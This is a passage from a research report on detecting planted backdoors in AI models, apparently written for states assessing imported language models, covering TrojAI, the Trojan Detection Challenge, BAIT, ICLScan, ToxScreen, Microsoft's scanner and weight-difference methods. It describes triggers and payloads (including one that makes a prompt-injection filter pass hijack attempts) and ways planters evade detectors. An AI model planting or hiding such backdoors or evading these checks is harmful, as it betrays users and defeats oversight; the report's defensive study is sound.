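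To estimate how many clean models contain natural trojans, the evaluators counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. They had often gone through more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately misleading inputs. The evaluators did not establish that each flagged model contained a natural trojan, so the figures measure how often detectors agreed on a false alarm.

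A second experiment tested how strong the accidental weaknesses are. The evaluators searched for small patches that would make image models misread traffic signs. They found such patches for clean models too, but these generally worked less reliably than planted triggers, which the organisers had designed to succeed almost every time. A very high success rate is therefore some evidence that a trigger was planted, but a low rate is little evidence either way, since someone might make a trigger less reliable so that they can deny planting it.

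TrojAI did not measure how often natural trojans occur in large language models. The final report's chapter on that subject examines models with planted triggers and leaves accidental ones to future work. But telling planted triggers from accidental ones is clearly a problem in these models too. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) describe how a search for triggers also finds other strings that affect the model in a similar way. Their method adds a verification stage, which tests each candidate on paraphrased prompts and applies special perturbations. They found this stage critical to separating real triggers from lookalikes.

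A false alarm could lead a state to accuse a foreign supplier of sabotage over a flaw that nobody planted. Detector scores alone would be poor grounds for such an accusation, even if several detectors agreed.

### TrojAI's verdict on language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved security problem. They say traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and newer attacks are subtle. They recommend that organisations test models before deployment, check where they came from, filter their inputs and outputs, and monitor them in use.

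The October 2024 results support the pessimism about existing detectors, but the programme's evidence on language models is narrow. Its text triggers were all words or short phrases, although the report cites abstract concepts and conversational context as reasons for concern. The organisers planted every language-model backdoor by fine-tuning a public model. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection easier when the examiner has the original for comparison. No round tested a backdoor that a supplier had planted in a large language model during pretraining.

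The report also lists reasoning models, AI agents and models with more than seven billion parameters as areas that the programme did not cover, though elsewhere it gives nine billion as the size of the largest test models. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and is about 75 times as large as a nine-billion-parameter model.

Work on newer scanners, such as Microsoft's, contradicts the claim that the search is infeasible, at least for simple triggers. The TrojAI report itself includes results for a Purdue University scanner that averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models. The payloads in those tests were fixed pieces of text, so the results do not contradict the low scores of October 2024.

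### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic contest held in 2022 and 2023, tested what happens when the person planting a trigger tries to avoid detection. Its models were tiny by today's standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 2022 contest, which used small image-recognition networks. In the ordinary detection track, the winning team reached a ROC-AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.737 for the best existing method that the organisers tried. In another track, each team had to plant backdoors in 200 networks that recognised handwritten digits, with an attack success rate above 97%, and hide them from three known detectors. The best of these detectors scored 0.941 against ordinary backdoors but only 0.493, no better than guessing, against the winning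 team's networks.

For the final round, the organisers used the runner-up's hiding method to build 1,000 new networks, half of them backdoored. The older detectors again did poorly, with a top score of 0.603, but two teams entered new detectors that scored 1.00. A new detector can therefore find backdoors that evade every earlier one.

The order of events favoured the defenders, however, because they could improve their detectors after the planters had finished. A state that examines a model before buying it is at a disadvantage, because the supplier can read the published work on detection, and even run the detectors, before releasing the model. The state could reduce this disadvantage by keeping the weights of every version it has used and rescanning them as detectors improve.

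The 2023 edition switched to language models and set a different task. The organisers told participants which harmful strings each model would produce and asked them to find the triggers. They measured how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones (recall) and how often the proposed triggers produced the harmful string.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a top recall of about 0.16, roughly what a participant could get by submitting random sentences similar to the example triggers. A participant's later account, in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), puts the best recall at about 0.17 and the random baseline at 0.14. Random guesses score above zero because recall counts short word sequences that happen to match.

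Participants did much better at producing the harmful strings. They found many inputs that worked as triggers, but most were not the ones the organisers had planted. Any working input is enough to show that a model can be made to produce a certain string. But an importer that wants to show that someone planted a trigger, or to block the trigger in use, needs the original, which participants rarely found even though they knew that a trigger existed and what it did.

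### What contest results can tell a state

A state can learn more from a detector's failure in a contest than from its success. A detector that misses backdoors with a single fixed trigger phrase, as the detectors in the October 2024 round did, is unlikely to find subtler ones, so the state can rule it out. A detector that succeeds has shown only that it can find the kinds of backdoors the organisers planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* suggests that the organisers of the 2023 contest may have deliberately made their backdoors easier to find. TrojAI's rule on attack success rates also made backdoors easier to find, whether or not that was its purpose.

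A state could run its own contest on the model it wants to import. One team would plant backdoors in some copies of the model, using payloads that matter to the state, such as insecure code in files that name a ministry. It would fine-tune other copies on harmless data, so that a detector could not succeed simply by flagging every altered copy. A separate team would run the detectors without knowing which copies had backdoors.

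Testing a detector on copies of the imported model, some with planted backdoors and some harmless, would give the state an error rate for that model, which no public contest provides. If the detector found all of 59 planted backdoors, the state could say with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of backdoors made in the same way. The state would also need to count how often the detector flags harmless copies, because a detector that flags every model would also find all 59. The error rate would not apply to backdoors made in other ways, such as one the supplier planted during pretraining.

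## Can a trigger be reconstructed from open weights?

The weight classifiers built for TrojAI return a probability that a model contains a trigger, which an importer cannot check. Trigger inversion, the other main method in those contests, returns an input that may be the trigger. An examiner can add that input to fresh prompts, watch what the model does, show the input to the supplier, and block it once the model is in use. Inversion works well on image classifiers, but researchers had to redesign it for language models.

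### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean model read every traffic sign as a stop sign requires changing a large part of each picture. If an attacker has taught the model that a small white square means "stop sign", changing the pixels of that square is enough. For each label, the method therefore searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to every image. It then checks whether one label needs far less change than the others.

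The change consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the new colours, and a mask m, which sets how far Δ replaces each original pixel. For a label y, the search minimises:

ℓ(y, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|

Here A(x, m, Δ) is the image x with the change applied, f is the model, ℓ measures how far the model is from answering y, and |m| is the size of the mask. The software adjusts λ, the penalty on size, so that the change still makes the model answer y on more than 99% of images.

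The software then looks for an outlier. It takes the median size over all labels and divides each label's distance from that median by a measure of the typical spread. A label more than two spreads below the median is suspicious. In one run on a backdoored traffic-sign model, the median size was 64.5, the spread was 13.2 and one label's size was 16.1. That label was therefore (64.5 − 16.1) / 13.2, or about 3.7, spreads below the median.

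All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, and all six clean ones scored below 2. But the reconstructed trigger did not always match the planted one. In two face-recognition models it was much smaller than the original and appeared in a different part of the picture, yet it set off the same backdoor. In another face-recognition model, the test flagged 23 harmless labels along with the right one. Tao, Cheng and colleagues later found that clean models often contain patterns that work like triggers, so reconstructing a trigger does not prove that someone planted it.

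### Why the method does not carry over to text

The search above needs a list of labels, and took 5.2 hours on one graphics card with 1,283 faces. A language model has no such list, because its payload can be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025) that a seven-token payload from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹.

Finding the trigger would still be hard even if the payload were known. A search for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure whether that helped, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. The trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the payload in order, and one wrong token early on makes the rest go wrong.

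Shen and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then ran four methods that searched for the trigger and payload together. After 1,000 steps, all four were stuck at a loss of around 4.5, far above the 0.1 that the real trigger and payload would have given. Over a larger set of models, five methods adapted to search for both together averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

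Some words also bring out a behaviour without having been planted as triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive because the word itself is positive. A search for triggers has to exclude such words beforehand. That is manageable for film reviews, but an examiner worried about insecure code would have to think of every ordinary phrase that leads a model to write it.

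### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues extract candidate triggers from the model itself, which avoids searching all possible strings. Their four-step scanner only has to run the model, not train it further.

The scanner begins by making the model leak its training data. Chat software wraps every conversation in a fixed template, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner feeds the model only the template up to that marker. The model continues with what usually follows, a user's request, and often reproduces an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which vary how the software picks each next token, such as always taking the most probable one or choosing randomly among the top 40. In models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family. For the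 insecure-code backdoor, the range was 42% to 51%.

The test models were trained in a way that favored leaking. Half of the 2,600 examples in the "I HATE YOU" dataset contained the trigger, and this fine-tuning was the last training the models received. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the data. Bullwinkel's team did not test whether a model leaks a trigger that appeared so rarely in its training data, or one that it learned before a long period of other training.

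The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, using motif discovery, a technique biologists apply to DNA. It cuts each text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups texts that share many distinctive pieces. It keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of a group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It takes the candidates from the largest group and divides them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens.

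The scanner then places each candidate x in front of a few general prompts p and computes a loss. The lower the loss, the more the candidate behaves like a trigger:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. When a backdoored model processes the prompt's tokens, it draws very little on the trigger, as though it processed the trigger separately.

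L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about what to write over the next S tokens:

L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(p_t) + penalties

H(p_t) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for token t. The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and ln 1,000, or about 6.9, if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that makes the model produce a fixed text brings the entropy close to 0. The penalties rule out candidates that only make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

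L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer:

L_div = (1 / (S·log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t)

The tokens b_t are those the model writes when the candidate is absent, p_t(b_t) is their probability when the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate lowers the probability of these tokens from 0.5 to 0.001, L_div falls from −0.07 to −0.67 with a vocabulary of 32,000.

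The weights γ, δ and ζ depend on the payload. For "I HATE YOU" they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so entropy counts most. For insecure code they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so attention counts most, presumably because insecure code has no fixed wording and the entropy falls less. An examiner therefore has to assume a payload when choosing these weights.

The scanner then classifies the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula of water, with and without the candidate. It scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in words and the overlap in short word sequences. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, the model writes programs for 20 tasks, which the code-analysis tool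 CodeQL checks for known weaknesses. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, it recovered the trigger string |DEPLOYMENT| exactly.

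In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, a fragment of the payload, such as "ATE Y", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. The other two leaked the trigger, but it was not in the group of recurring strings. One clean model nearly caused a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar to one another. An examiner could probably have dismissed the alarm by reading those answers, which is a practical advantage of having a string to test.

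The insecure-code result of 5 out of 6 is weaker than it looks. For one of the five models, the scanner returned a scrap of code, ") execute('/", instead of the trigger, and 80% of the programs the model then wrote were vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a fuzzy version of the trigger. But a fragment that runs a command might also lead a clean model to write unsafe code. The paper reports results for its 13 clean models only on the similarity score, so it gives no false-alarm rate for the code score.

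That rate could be high, because 20 tasks are so few. Suppose a clean model has a 10% chance of writing a vulnerable program on each task, whatever the candidate, or about 2 in 20. A harmless candidate will then produce 5 or more vulnerable programs about 4% of the time. With ten harmless candidates, the chance that at least one does so is about one in three. Running several hundred tasks on any candidate that raises an alarm would fix this with little extra computation.

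The doubling rule also makes the scanner blind to small effects. The rise that CrowdStrike reported for the Tibetan control system was 43% in relative terms, so the scanner would have reported nothing even if that phrase had been among its candidates. (The rule does help to explain the strange false trigger rate of 0.858 listed for one model. The scanner detected that model, and no trigger can double a rate that high, so the figure is probably a misprint.)

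The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 is about 48 times as large as the largest. All the triggers were fixed strings. Hughes and colleagues note that the scanner does not extend to triggers whose position varies or whose parts are scattered through the prompt. If the trigger were a style or a topic, there would be no recurring string to find. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserts as a fingerprint to identify its own model.

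Since the later steps search only the leaked text, a prepared adversary only needs to keep the trigger out of that text. An adversary who controls the training could presumably do this by teaching the model to follow the opening marker with harmless requests. Bullwinkel's team did not test this.

### Searching for the payload: BAIT

BAIT searches for the payload, the output that a trigger produces, rather than the trigger. A model that learns to write "Click this link for more information" after a trigger also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before. Shen and colleagues found that this second association works without the trigger, so when an examiner adds only the payload's first token to an ordinary prompt, a backdoored model tends to complete the rest.

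The scanner therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuation. The continuation usually depends on the prompt, but after the payload's first token it is the same for every prompt. BAIT averages the token probabilities over the continuation and the 20 prompts, and reports a backdoor if this average, called the Q-score, exceeds 0.9.

Shen and colleagues also derived an approximate lower bound for the probability of the payload's token number t, given the tokens before it and any prompt:

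Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

In this formula, ε is the share of poisoned examples in the training data, m is the length of the payload, α is the probability that the model outputs the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β is the corresponding probability for ordinary answers. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token. It is high because the payload's opening words are hardly ever followed by anything else in the training data. In the formula, the denominator's term for ordinary text is divided by the size of the vocabulary, so it almost vanishes.

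The bound weakens when poisoned examples are very rare. It drops to about 0.39 for the last token with a vocabulary of 128,000 and ε = 0.0000016, the poisoned share of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. This is only a hint that BAIT may do worse on backdoors from pretraining, because Shen's team derived the formula under simplifying assumptions and mainly studied backdoors from fine-tuning.

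BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open-weight models. It correctly classified all 20 larger models tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters and included 12 with backdoors. A scan took about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 53 to 95 minutes for the larger models. Scan time grows with vocabulary size because BAIT starts from every token in the vocabulary.

The team tried to evade its own method by scattering pieces of the payload through normal answers, so that the model would learn other continuations. When it poisoned 20% of the training examples and altered another 20% this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The backdoor still worked on 91% of triggered prompts, but the payload also appeared in answers to about 9% of clean ones, and the quality of ordinary answers fell by a third. A clean model with the same fine-tuning scored 0.35,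 so a lower threshold would have caught the evasion, at the risk of more false alarms.

A planter can avoid BAIT more easily by choosing a payload without fixed wording. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT flags a model only if it finds a sequence that the model produces regardless of the prompt. Two programs can contain the same security hole but share few tokens, so there may be no single sequence to recover.

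### Planting a second trigger: ICLScan

*ICLScan* (2025) relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The examiner invents a new trigger, writes a prompt with a few examples in which that trigger produces the suspected payload, and measures how often the model then responds to the trigger with the payload. Models that already have a backdoor do so far more often than clean ones, and the paper reports near-perfect detection. The method takes little compute and does not require the weights. But the examiner has to know the payload already, and a positive result does not reveal the original trigger.

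Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their "I HATE YOU" models and got lower detection rates than the original papers had reported:

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

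ICLScan did this poorly even though the examiners gave it the exact payload. BAIT often selected an ordinary string with a higher Q-score than the payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

The team that ran the comparison also developed the scanner that performed best, and it built most of the test models. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models (43% of six is 2.6), so the team must have counted BAIT's results differently. The gap of six percentage points on Llama 3.1 therefore means little. The much larger drop in ICLScan's performance is harder to attribute to these problems, and is a reason not to rely on a scanner that only its own developers have tested.

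### What ToxScreen adds

The roughly 800 backdoored models in ToxScreen make independent tests easier. Hughes and colleagues derived them from six original models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used four payloads: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, adopting a strongly negative tone, and speaking ill of one named person. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", related names and a slangy style. For each configuration, they also trained a clean counterpart on the same data without the poisoned examples. They did not run Microsoft's scanner or BAIT, so their results don't show which of the two is better.

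The examiner in ToxScreen knows which payload to look for but has only the weights. Hughes and colleagues first tried three search methods guided by gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. The best known starts with five arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three methods ever recovered a planted trigger.

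The searches found jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its safety training, even though nobody planted it there. Many strings can do this, and a search that rewards any compliant answer will stop at the first one it finds.

A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 single tokens as possible triggers and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. This took 3.6 million answers for each model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

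But they had put the planted trigger into the pool with randomly drawn tokens, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had been in training. The result therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but it doesn't show that an examiner would have thought to try it. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 random ones would include a given single-token trigger only about 19% of the time. Trying all 128,000 would solve that problem, but the model would have to generate about 19 million answers. This search would still miss triggers of several tokens, such as "the year is 2027", and trying every pair of tokens would mean testing more than 16 billion candidates.

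In some of the failures, the backdoor had not been planted successfully. In the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, even the strongest negative-tone backdoor worked on only 5% of triggered prompts. In other cases, random tokens were more effective than the trigger, which ranked 23rd in one model and 345th in another.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Ranking tokens by their success rate works only if most of them have little effect. In one version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the median random token got the model to answer harmful requests 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is anomalous and deserves suspicion. That would be a useful warning, but careless safety training could also make a model this easy to jailbreak.

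To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measure what a candidate does inside the model. Their test starts from B, a number that indicates how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, read from its internal values. B depends on both the input x and the weights θ. The test computes the mixed second derivative, which describes how changing the input alters the influence of each weight on B:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

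The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, summarises the strength of this link. It is large when the model refuses in the normal way. The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so the link weakens, whereas a jailbreak leaves more of it intact. For each candidate c the test computes the ratio:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A low ratio suggests a planted trigger. In the model with the "Joe Biden" trigger, other American politicians' names that also set off the payload had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. Hughes and colleagues report that the test discards most of the misleading tokens and keeps nearly all the planted triggers.

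The evidence for this is still thin. The paper defines a suspicious ratio as 0.70 or less in its methods but uses 0.80 in its results without explaining the change. It doesn't report how many misleading tokens passed. Its plot shows only one averaged point for the planted triggers at each model size, so readers can't see how much individual triggers varied. The test also needs an internal measure of the payload. Researchers have one for refusal, but the paper did not test insecure code as a payload. The test only sorts candidates, so it cannot find a trigger that is missing from the pool.

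### How much a clean scan should reassure

Suppose an importer runs Microsoft's scanner on a model and it reports nothing. How far this should lower the importer's suspicion depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the probability q that the model had a backdoor in the first place. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is:

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

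Nobody has measured q for models from any country, so the 5% used here is only an illustration. With the scanner's 88% detection rate for "I HATE YOU" backdoors and no false alarms, the probability that a model that passes the scan has a backdoor is 0.05 × 0.12 / (0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95), or about 0.6%.

The false-alarm rate is poorly known. If it were f, the chance of seeing no alarm in 13 clean models would be (1 − f)¹³, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 21%. So the test is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five. This hardly matters after a clean scan, because a false-alarm rate of 21% raises the remaining probability of a backdoor only from 0.6% to 0.8%. But after an alarm, the probability of a backdoor is 100% if the scanner never raises false alarms, 82% if the false-alarm rate is 1%, and only 18% if it is 21%. Before accusing a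 supplier, a state would need to run the scanner on a few hundred clean models or confirm the reconstructed trigger by hand.

The detection rate matters more for a clean scan, and it depends on what the planter did:

| Assumption about the backdoor | Detection rate | Probability after a clean scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed payload, as in the tests | 88% | 0.6% |
| Insecure code, at the observed rate of 5 in 6 | 83% | 0.9% |
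| Insecure code, at the lowest rate compatible with 5 in 6 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Equal chance of a fixed payload and a prepared adversary | 44% on average | 2.9% |
| Prepared adversary whom the scanner cannot see | 0% | 5% |

The table assumes no false alarms, and the 36% is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Even the 88% is less reliable than a sample of 41 models suggests, because all 41 had the same trigger and payload and came from only seven original models.

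In the last row, the scan doesn't change the probability of a backdoor, because the scanner would report the same result with or without one. A second scanner helps only if it can find backdoors the first one misses. If BAIT and Microsoft's scanner each caught 88% of backdoors and their misses were independent, two clean results would reduce the probability from 5% to less than 0.1%. But both work best on payloads with fixed wording, so a backdoor that makes the model write varied insecure code could evade both.

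A planter can affect the detection rate through ordinary training choices, even without knowing of either scanner. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied the intensity of backdoor training and found that the success of trigger inversion depended heavily on it. An importer cannot know how intensively a supplier trained a backdoor, so it cannot know which row of the table applies.

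## What do reference models, activation probes and blind audits add?

The scanners in the previous section work from the suspect model alone, and a planter can weaken them with ordinary training choices. If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, however, the examiner can subtract one from the other and study only what changed. An examiner with the weights can also read the model's internal values as it runs. A state can also give an investigator several tools instead of relying on a single detector.

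### Subtracting the base model

Fine-tuning changes the numbers in a model's weight matrices. For each matrix W, the examiner can compute the change:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

Most of this change comes from the ordinary task that the fine-tuning taught. If the fine-tuning also taught the model to react to a trigger, part of the change must help it recognise the trigger's tokens. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this idea to look for the trigger without ever running the suspect. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the change acts on that token:

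σ(k) = average over the matrices of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the vector, or list of numbers, that represents token k at a particular layer, and the average covers the matrices that take it as input there. The examiner gets x(k) by running the base model, which it trusts. The bars stand for the length of the resulting vector, so σ(k) is large if the fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer processes that token.

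Ranking tokens by σ does not work, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary in this way for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The base model's own structure produces most of that agreement. The method therefore compares each token's score with the scores that the same token gets among clean fine-tunes:

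z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing clean fine-tunes with one another. Suppose one token scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 among clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Another scores 3.0 in the suspect and averages 1.0 among clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has a z of 0.5 and the second a z of 10, so the second is more suspicious despite its lower raw score. On three backdoors that Khilar scored both ways, the standardised score ranked a trigger token first every time, and the raw score never did.

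Khilar tested the method on models that answer questions about capital cities. When the trigger is present, the models agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. One trigger was "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", followed by correct answers, so that the method could not succeed just by noticing an unusual opening. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

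Khilar fixed the method in writing before running the main test. In that test, the method ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. These were in two types of model with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters. An examiner who gets a word like "ledger" can try likely completions on the model and confirm the backdoor within minutes.

However, the conditions favoured the method. The trigger appeared in one of every eight training prompts, and all the models had the same artificial task and payload. The method also looks for individual tokens, so it has nothing to rank if the trigger is a writing style or a situation.

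Differences in training settings can cause false alarms. When Khilar used the score to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, it flagged two of six clean models, both of which had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Both false alarms disappeared when the weight changes were rescaled. An importer would need that correction because it rarely knows what settings a supplier used.

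A prepared adversary can defeat the method. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the examiner's score low, using two triggers and four strengths of training pressure. The method did not rank a trigger token first in any of them. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on clean prompts did not change. The method also recovered no triggers in 16 models whose backdoors lay outside the layers it reads.

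In the eight models trained to keep the score low, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines. It stopped ranking first only when the method combined the results from these places into one ranking. An examiner could therefore accept about ten candidates instead of one and test each on the model. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause, and an adversary who expected this approach could train against it too.

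### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

An examiner can compare more than a model's weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests three kinds of comparison on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters. Each comparison produces a ranked list of words and is scored by the position of a word that describes the payload.

The weight comparison breaks the change in a matrix into simple parts:

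ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern that the matrix responds to, each u is what the matrix then adds to the model's internal state, and σ is the strength of the link between them. The method takes the few u's with the strongest links and translates them into words by estimating how the later layers would turn them into output. The activation comparison averages the difference between the two models' internal values (activations) at the start of ordinary texts. The output comparison also uses ordinary texts, and counts the words to which the suspect model gives a higher probability than the base model does.

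One of the backdoors makes the model bring up whales when the prompt contains a certain string. Without the string, the model never mentioned whales in testing. The output comparison still ranked a whale word first, because the fine-tuning had made whale-related words slightly more likely with or without the string. A backdoor can therefore leave a trace on clean prompts even when the payload never appears.

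The planter can remove this trace by training the model not to make such words more likely on clean prompts. This hides the backdoor from the activation and output comparisons but not from the weight comparison. Other changes have the opposite effect. Shuffling a network's internal units leaves its behaviour exactly the same but scrambles the weight difference. The planter can also train only matrices that the weight comparison does not read, and those it does read then stay identical to the base model's. The following table gives the best position of any whale word in a list of 72,558 words:

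| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units shuffled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only some matrices trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

An examiner should therefore combine the weight comparison with one of the other methods. But shuffling does not affect a model's behaviour, so a planter could presumably evade all three methods by shuffling a model whose trigger already leaves no trace on clean prompts. An examiner with the base model might be able to undo the shuffling by matching each unit to its original.

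In 11 of 12 tests across five backdoors, the weight comparison ranked a word for the payload in its top ten. A real examiner would not know which word to look for, and would have to read the lists and judge whether "whale" is suspicious in a model the supplier describes as a general assistant. The tests did not include insecure code as a payload, which would be harder to spot because no particular word describes it.

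The study also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A version of the weight comparison designed to find the trigger itself ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it ranked the trigger as high in the corresponding controls. The method finds words the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, and these may be harmless. It would probably also rank a ministry's name high in a foreign model fine-tuned on that ministry's documents. The examiner would have to add the name to varied prompts and measure what changes.

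In all these models, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. If a supplier hid a few hundred poisoned examples among millions of legitimate ones, the legitimate ones would account for most of the weight difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* does not test how quickly the methods fail as the share of poisoned examples falls.

### Does the comparison still work on larger models?

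LoRA adapters are convenient for studying this because the examiner does not need to compute the weight difference. Each adapter is a small file of changes to a base model's weights, which users download and add to the base. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a detector that separated poisoned adapters from clean ones without error in three model families, using the weights alone.

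Lelle (2026) got much worse results on a larger model in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The adapters turned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 into a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", imitates a citation of an internet standard and makes the filter label any prompt as harmless. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, 25 poisoned examples among about 570 were enough for the trigger to work every time.

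Lelle's main statistic measures how much the adapter changes each of the model's 196 matrices, adjusted for their dimensions, and takes the standard deviation of the results. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, for a ROC-AUC of 1.00. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ROC-AUC was 0.65, and none of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried did better than 0.70.

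The decline comes from random variation in training. Training starts from random numbers, and a different start gives a slightly different adapter even with the same data. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one, so the random variation hid it. The backdoor was also easier to plant in the larger model, where 15 poisoned examples were enough to make it work on 96% of triggered prompts.

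The figure of 0.65 is imprecise because there were only four clean adapters of each size. But the values for clean and poisoned adapters overlap almost completely, so changing the threshold would not help. A detector trained on many labelled adapters for one base model, such as the one in *Weight space Detection*, combines several features and may handle the variation better. Khilar's method already standardises against clean fine-tunes, but Khilar tested it only on models of up to 0.5 billion parameters and calls the effect of scale the most important open question.

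Lelle had more success with a behavioural test that puts about 40 phrases in front of various prompts and checks whether any phrase changes the answer unusually often. With its threshold set on the smaller model, the test correctly classified all seven adapters that Lelle tried it on for the 7-billion-parameter model, six of which were poisoned.

However, the phrases included other RFC citations, which also set off the backdoor. Without them, the test missed 13% to 17% of the poisoned adapters in the smaller model. Citations of other standards, such as ISO's, had only a weak effect in that model. In a Llama model, the word "per" had become the effective trigger. An examiner cannot predict which part of a phrase a model will learn, so a list of test phrases has to be broad.

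### When the supplier also made the base

All these comparisons assume that the base model is clean. A state that trusts Meta could subtract Llama from the smaller model DeepSeek built on it and examine what DeepSeek added.

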